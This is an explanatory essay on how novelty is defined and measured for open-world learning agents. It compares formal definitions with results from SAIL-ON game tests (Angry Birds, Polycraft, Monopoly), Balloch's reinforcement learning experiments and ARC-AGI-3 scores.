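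A somewhat incomplete theory may also be worth accepting. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* reports that the phrase "open-world learning" has led some researchers to think the problem must be entirely unconstrained, and calls this unrealistic. An agent that has to adapt after little experience needs limits on the explanations it considers. For agents in physical environments, the paper suggests assuming that long-term knowledge consists of concepts, maps, skills and natural processes. Unlike the 2021 framework, a theory of novelty with this assumption could turn out to be wrong, for instance if an agent met a change it could not learn by revising any of the four.

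### New to the agent or new to the environment?

Molineaux and colleagues define novelty as a difference between two environments, not by an agent's experience. They trace this approach to Wiggins's theory of creativity, in which a creative work is novel if it did not exist before. They accept that definitions based on an agent's experience can show how well prepared a particular agent is, but object that such definitions do not allow fair comparisons between agents.

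Suppose two robots clean the same waxed floor. The first misses half of it, and the second, which has cleaned a waxed floor before, misses a tenth. Under an agent-relative definition, the wax is novel only to the first robot, so the test compares one robot's response to novelty with the other's routine work. Molineaux and colleagues would accept the comparison under such a definition only if the robots' histories matched exactly. This condition is very hard to meet for agents that act, because two copies of one robot in identical houses will have different histories as soon as one turns left and the other turns right.

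The best reply is that the experiences do not have to be identical. It is enough that neither agent has met anything close to the test state. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two records, and the examiner uses the same dissimilarity function and threshold for both, she can require that

$$\min_{w \in E_1 \cup E_2} D(w, \check{w}) > \delta$$

The state $\check{w}$ is then novel relative to each record, because the nearest state in either record is at least as far away as the nearest state in the two combined.

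Suppose the first robot has cleaned floors with grips of 75, 80 and 82, and the second has cleaned floors with grips of 60 and 90. A waxed floor with a grip of 30 differs by 45 from the closest floor the first robot has cleaned and by 30 from the closest the second has cleaned. With a threshold of 15, it is novel for both. If the second robot had also cleaned a ballroom with a grip of 35, the smallest difference would be 5, so the waxed floor would not be novel for that robot and the examiner would have to choose another test. Prijatelj and colleagues allow such a comparison by letting a researcher specify the observer or evidence relative to which something is novel.

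This reply has limits. The test may still favour the second robot, because the wax is closer to that robot's experience. The examiner also needs both robots' records, which she may not have if the robots came from different manufacturers or learned from data that nobody kept.

However, an examiner who uses the environment-relative definition needs the same information to interpret her results. She can say that both robots faced the same change and that the second cleaned better, but without the second robot's history, she cannot tell whether it adapted to the wax or already knew how to drive on it. She also has to choose how to describe the environments, since repainting the walls is a change only if the description includes colour.

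Molineaux and colleagues are therefore right that a test needs a description of the change that does not depend on the agent being tested. But if the test is meant to measure how agents respond to the unfamiliar, the examiner must also report how much the change differs from what each agent has already encountered.

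## Do the formal definitions predict what agents find difficult?

SAIL-ON's organisers hoped that a measure of novelty would correspond to difficulty. If it did, an engineer could estimate how well a robot would clean a waxed floor without first testing it on one. Several theories make predictions about difficulty, and researchers have tested them mostly in games, where they can change a rule and repeat the same game hundreds of times.

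### What the theories predict

Langley predicted that agents would recover more easily from changes to categories and attributes, which he counts as structures, than from changes to interactions and capabilities, which he counts as processes.

Langley also predicted that global changes would harm performance more than local ones, but that agents would recover faster from the global changes. If the whole ocean around his underwater vehicle becomes more viscous, every movement goes slightly wrong but also gives the agent data about the new viscosity. Langley warned that researchers can test such claims only for a specific task. For example, a change in the landscape's colour may have no effect on a vehicle that collects objects.

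SAIL-ON's own categories suggest another prediction, that higher levels of novelty are harder for agents. According to Langley, the programme's description tentatively ranked its original nine types of novelty. The eight levels that replaced them are not officially ranked, but a table by Doctor and colleagues shows that the programme began with objects and left rules, goals and events to its third phase.

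Boult and colleagues expected trouble where world dissimilarity and observation dissimilarity disagree, as they do about the wax on the vacuum cleaner's floor.

### How testers use secret novelties

In a SAIL-ON test, an agent plays a series of games called a trial or tournament. The first games are normal, and from some unannounced point on, every game contains the novelty. The testers keep most novelties secret from the agents' developers. Musliner and colleagues, who built one of the agents, describe getting only a small set of examples. Agents start each trial without anything they learned in earlier ones.

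Kejriwal and Thomas give the example of a 40-game Monopoly tournament in which the novelty begins at game 10. The agent plays against three programs that do not adapt, and the testers compare its share of wins before and after the change. They also record its share of wins near the end, when it has had time to learn. The novelty can vary between games, for instance if the simulator picks three, four or five dice at random before each one.

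The programme's main measure of detection is the share of correctly detected trials. A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent raises no alarm during the normal games and at least one afterwards. The detection delay is the average number of novel games up to and including the first alarm, calculated only for correctly detected trials. An agent that detects only the most obvious novelties can therefore have a very short delay.

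An agent can also score well by luck. Suppose a trial has 10 normal games followed by 40 novel ones, and a detector ignores the games and raises an alarm after each one with a probability of 4%. It stays silent through the normal games 66% of the time and raises at least one alarm during the novel games 80% of the time, so it "correctly detects" novelty in about 53% of trials. Musliner and colleagues met this problem with their Angry Birds agent. When they removed a partly random detector, the agent raised fewer false alarms but also made fewer correct detections.

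Gamage and colleagues measure recovery by both the success rate late in the novel phase and the average over the whole phase. If an agent fails the first 20 of 40 novel tasks and passes the rest, its success rate is 100% in the second half but 50% overall, a difference that reflects how slowly it adapted.

In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue that a fully developed system should be "antifragile", meaning that, like the immune system, it should get better at handling adverse events by going through them. A test that resets the agent before each trial cannot show this improvement from one novelty to the next.

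### Does difficulty rise with the level of novelty?

Gamage and colleagues' Angry Birds tests, NovPhy, include one novelty for each of SAIL-ON's eight levels. They gave the tests to 47 people, none of them experienced players, and to 11 programs. The table compares the people with DQN Adapt, a reinforcement learning program with an added component for adapting to novelty. The figures are success rates on the last two of four novel tasks for people and on the last 20 of 40 for the program.

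| Level | Novelty | People | DQN Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | A pig or block has a new colour | 95% | 79% |
| 2. Agents | A fan blows objects to the right | 85% | 73% |
| 3. Actions | An upward air current becomes stronger | 78% | 56% |
| 4. Relations | The slingshot moves from the left to the right | 97% | 0% |
| 5. Interactions | Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 75% |
| 6. Environments | Gravity is inverted | 92% | 1% |
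| 7. Goals | The air current pushes down instead of up | 78% | 45% |
| 8. Events | A storm starts after the first bird dies | 76% | 21% |

Success tends to fall as the level rises. The rank correlation between level and success is about −0.5 for people and −0.6 for the program, where −1 would mean every higher level was harder. But chance could easily produce such values with only eight levels, and the exceptions are large. The program failed almost completely with the moved slingshot and inverted gravity, which were among the easiest novelties for people.

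Gamage and colleagues attribute these failures to the program's design. It chooses a target, and a separate trajectory planner then calculates how to launch the bird, assuming the normal environment. The program can learn to choose different targets, but it cannot correct the planner. We can therefore infer from its near-zero scores which part of the program can learn, but little about how difficult the novelties are in general.

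*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger study in Polycraft, a Minecraft-like world where the task is again to make a pogo stick. A separate evaluation team ran 864 tournaments with 288 novelties, 36 of which the developers had seen. The next table gives the results for the basic agent, which uses symbolic reasoning and planning.

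| Category | Trials correctly detected | Games with a pogo stick made |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.9% | 82.9% |
| Attributes | 86.7% | 58.5% |
| Representations | 85.0% | 66.7% |
| Agents | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| Actions | 61.1% | 94.4% |
| Relations | 96.3% | 48.4% |
| Interactions | 64.2% | 65.4% |
| Environments | 92.2% | 41.1% |
| Goals | 70.0% | 81.2% |
| Events | 77.3% | 48.8% |

The rank correlation between level and success is −0.43 across the eight levels, excluding the separate categories of attributes and representations. Changed goals (level 7) caused about as little difficulty as new objects (level 1), and changed actions (level 3) caused the least. Both studies therefore only weakly support the assumption that higher levels are harder, and neither would let an engineer predict an agent's result from the level alone.

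### Structures, processes and global changes

NovPhy's results agree with Langley's prediction about structures and processes. The new colour was easier than magnetism for people and for DQN Adapt. A version of DQN Adapt that did not learn after the change succeeded 65% of the time with the new colour and 10% with magnetism. But this is not a strong test of the prediction, because the colour hardly affects how to aim, which is the problem Langley warned about. Magnetism is also hard to classify, since we could describe it as a new attribute of the wooden objects.

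In Polycraft, the basic agent handled new objects better than new interactions, as Langley predicted, but it handled changed attributes worse. The programme's categories are a poor test of his prediction, though, because they don't always match his. For example, the agent normally collects rubber from a tap on a tree, but in one novelty it has to break the tap to get the rubber. The programme classes this as a change of attribute, although it changes the effects of actions, which Langley counts as processes.

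In Monopoly, changing an attribute can disrupt the whole game. Kejriwal and Thomas turned every property green except Boardwalk and Park Place, which left only two colour groups. In most runs, different players bought those two properties and neither would sell. Each player receives $200 per circuit, so the game tended to go on for ever. Games with extra dice, or with one square stretched over several spaces, ended within 200 to 500 circuits. The demonstration shows how much a colour change can disrupt play, but not how hard it is to recover from, because the players could not adapt to novelty.

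Langley's prediction about global changes has some support from studies of detection. *Unsupervised Novelty Characterization in Physical Environments Using Qualitative Spatial Relations* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that learns from observing Angry Birds how pairs of objects behave. For each pair, it records whether the objects touch or overlap, how they move relative to each other, their direction and distance, and whether both still exist. For example, it might learn that a wooden block disappears when a red bird hits it.

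The program learned 593 kinds of change from 170 game levels, each played ten times. It then watched unfamiliar levels and counted repeated changes that matched none of these. When there was no novelty, the count stayed below ten. Rotating the picture by 180 degrees affected almost every object, and the program could clearly detect it after five levels. The program needed 20 levels to reliably detect a bouncier red bird or a tougher wooden block, and it often missed a red bird with more drag even after 20 levels.

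These results fit Langley's argument that global changes provide more evidence. However, the program could also detect a new type of bird after five levels, although the change was local and the bird behaved exactly like a red one. None of the known changes applied to the bird because its type was new. The program therefore easily detected a novelty that required no change in how to play. Li and colleagues did not test whether a player could recover from any of the five novelties.

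NovPhy tests recovery from a global change, inverted gravity. People succeeded in 85% of all their tasks with inverted gravity, compared with 58% for magnetism, so they had little trouble with a change that affected every moving object. DQN Adapt gained nothing from the extra evidence because it could not change its trajectory planner. Langley's prediction seems to hold only for agents that can revise the part of their knowledge the global change has made wrong.

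### When the agent cannot observe the change

Human results in NovPhy partly support Boult and colleagues' prediction. Players could not see the stronger air current, the magnetism or the reversed air current until they interacted with them. They took 1.12 to 1.19 tasks on average to detect these novelties, compared with 1.00 to 1.05 for the others. Their average success late in the trial was 75% for the three hidden novelties and 89% for the five visible ones. But Gamage and colleagues note that tasks with hidden novelties often required more accurate shots, which could also explain the lower success.

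The learning programs in NovPhy are a poor test of this prediction because the testers told them when the novelty began. A better comparison is a Polycraft novelty in which a rival that normally competes for resources gains the ability to trade. In one variant, the rival behaves like an ordinary trader, and the component of the agent that predicts other agents' actions soon detects the change. In another, the same component never detects the change, because the rival behaves almost as before unless the agent interacts with it.

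Hidden changes are not always harder to handle, though. The basic Polycraft agent was worst at detecting changed actions, yet it made the pogo stick in 94.4% of those games. When Goel and colleagues added the component that predicts other agents, detection rose from 61.1% to 74.1% for changed actions and from 70.0% to 95.6% for changed goals, but success rates rose by only 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points. Most of the changes the basic agent missed probably made little difference to its task. Regret in the 2021 framework would reflect this, unlike the framework's two dissimilarity measures.

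Better detection can even coincide with worse performance. The version of the agent with both this component and a reinforcement learner detected novelty most often, in 88.7% of trials, but made the pogo stick in only 61.9% of games, compared with 64.4% for the basic agent. Goel and colleagues suggest that the agent's exploration changed how others behaved, and that it mistook this change for novelty and explored further. They ran each version only once, so a difference of a few percentage points could also be due to chance.

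The two measures disagree in the other direction for the rotated picture in Li and colleagues' study. The observations changed greatly while the physics of the game stayed the same, and the program detected the change easily. Detection therefore depends on how much of the change the agent observes, and disagreement between the two measures is alone a poor guide to it.

### The same novelty for different agents

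Goel and colleagues also define types of novelty by their effect on a particular agent's plans. With a prohibitive novelty, no plan the agent can make from what it knows will work, but a plan that accounted for the novelty would. An obstructive novelty makes one of the agent's actions fail, and a beneficial novelty allows a shorter plan. A nuisance novelty neither obstructs the task nor makes it easier, though Boult and colleagues use "nuisance" differently.

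These types are more closely related to difficulty than the SAIL-ON levels are, because their definitions include the effect on the agent. This also makes some of their predictions uninformative. An experimenter would learn very little from finding that prohibitive novelties caused more failures than nuisance novelties. Predicting how long an agent needs to find a new plan would be more useful, but the definitions don't predict this.

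Even with the same agent and the same novelty, the outcome can depend on luck. When the tap stopped giving rubber, the Polycraft agent usually gave up, because its search for alternatives did not cover actions that involve both a tap and a tree. But occasionally the rival cut down the tree that held the tap. The agent then broke the tap to move it to another tree, unexpectedly received rubber, and learned how to complete the task.

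Balloch compared three learning programs, PPO, Dreamer and his own WorldCloner, on his three types of novelty. Barrier novelties lengthen the best solution, shortcut novelties shorten it, and delta novelties change it without affecting its length. PPO learns directly from rewards, Dreamer learns a model of the environment and trains in it, and WorldCloner learns explicit rules.

| Novelty | Result |
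|---|---|
| Delta: a different key opens the door | Dreamer adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO |
| Shortcut: lava becomes safe | WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO, and Dreamer never found the shortcut |
| Barrier: safe lava becomes harmful | Dreamer and WorldCloner adapted equally fast, and PPO never regained its best performance |

Dreamer had the most trouble with the shortcut, while PPO failed to recover fully from the barrier. This suggests that the type of novelty doesn't determine its difficulty for all three programs, although averages over three runs are weak evidence. Dreamer's failure fits the idea that an agent can miss a shortcut because its old route still works. In a separate comparison of 11 exploration methods, Balloch measured the speed of adaptation only in runs that had mastered the task both before and after the change, so a method that usually failed could still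 get a good speed score.

Difficulty may also depend on the complexity of the domain. Doctor and colleagues propose a measure of this complexity with two parts. One part depends on the agent and covers its goals, plans and skills. The other, intrinsic complexity, includes the variety of things in the environment and the variety of ways to complete the task. A novelty can increase one kind of variety while reducing the other. For example, a boulder placed in a maze adds a new kind of object but makes the task simpler if it blocks a wrong path.

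Doctor and colleagues use CartPole to illustrate one way to measure complexity, which is by the size of the smallest agent that can do the task. Here, size is the number of layers in a neural network trained with one value of gravity and tested with another. Networks generally needed more layers when gravity increased than when it decreased, a difference that a measure of novelty based only on the size of the change in gravity would miss. The researchers present their framework as an early proposal and leave open whether tasks in a more complex domain are always more difficult.

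### Games with unstated rules

In the SAIL-ON tests, an agent starts with a familiar version of its task. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, the player starts with an unfamiliar game and has to discover its rules by acting. People can solve all the games. The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score of any leading AI model at the time of release was 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to the Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

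This score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games, as well as on the model. The Foundation used its standard harness. With another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the information available to the model, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, distinguishes situations that are new only to a system from those that are also new to its developers. The distinction matters to such a test because developers can prepare a system for situations it has never met. Suppose a programmer expects that rooks might one day move like bishops and writes a routine for that case. If the program copes with its first such game, the programmer deserves the credit for anticipating the change.

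We can add this idea to the formal definitions by counting the developers' knowledge as part of what is already known, as the 2025 framework of Prijatelj and colleagues allows, but nobody can list everything a team of developers has seen or imagined. SAIL-ON's secrecy was a partial substitute for such a list, but the developers knew the general categories of novelty. Kejriwal and Thomas also describe occasionally releasing some of the secret novelties so that teams could improve their agents.

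ARC-AGI-3 scores measure success at learning unstated rules, which is closest to recovery in the SAIL-ON tests. They do not measure novelty in any of the formal senses. The games have no known and unknown classes for the model to sort. A theory of environment transformations would compare each game with an earlier version, and there isn't one. Boult and colleagues' definition would need a record of the model's experience and a dissimilarity function for games, and the score uses neither. The score also does not measure how improbable the model found its observations. It is obvious to the player that the game is new, so there are no false alarms or detection delays to count.

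The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% could mean that models have become much better at learning rules, or that the games are less new to developers, who have known the format since March and could prepare models for similar games. The score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. An examiner could learn more by secretly changing a rule in a game the model had already mastered, then measuring how long the model took to notice and to recover. Even then, the examiner could not be sure that no developer had anticipated the change.
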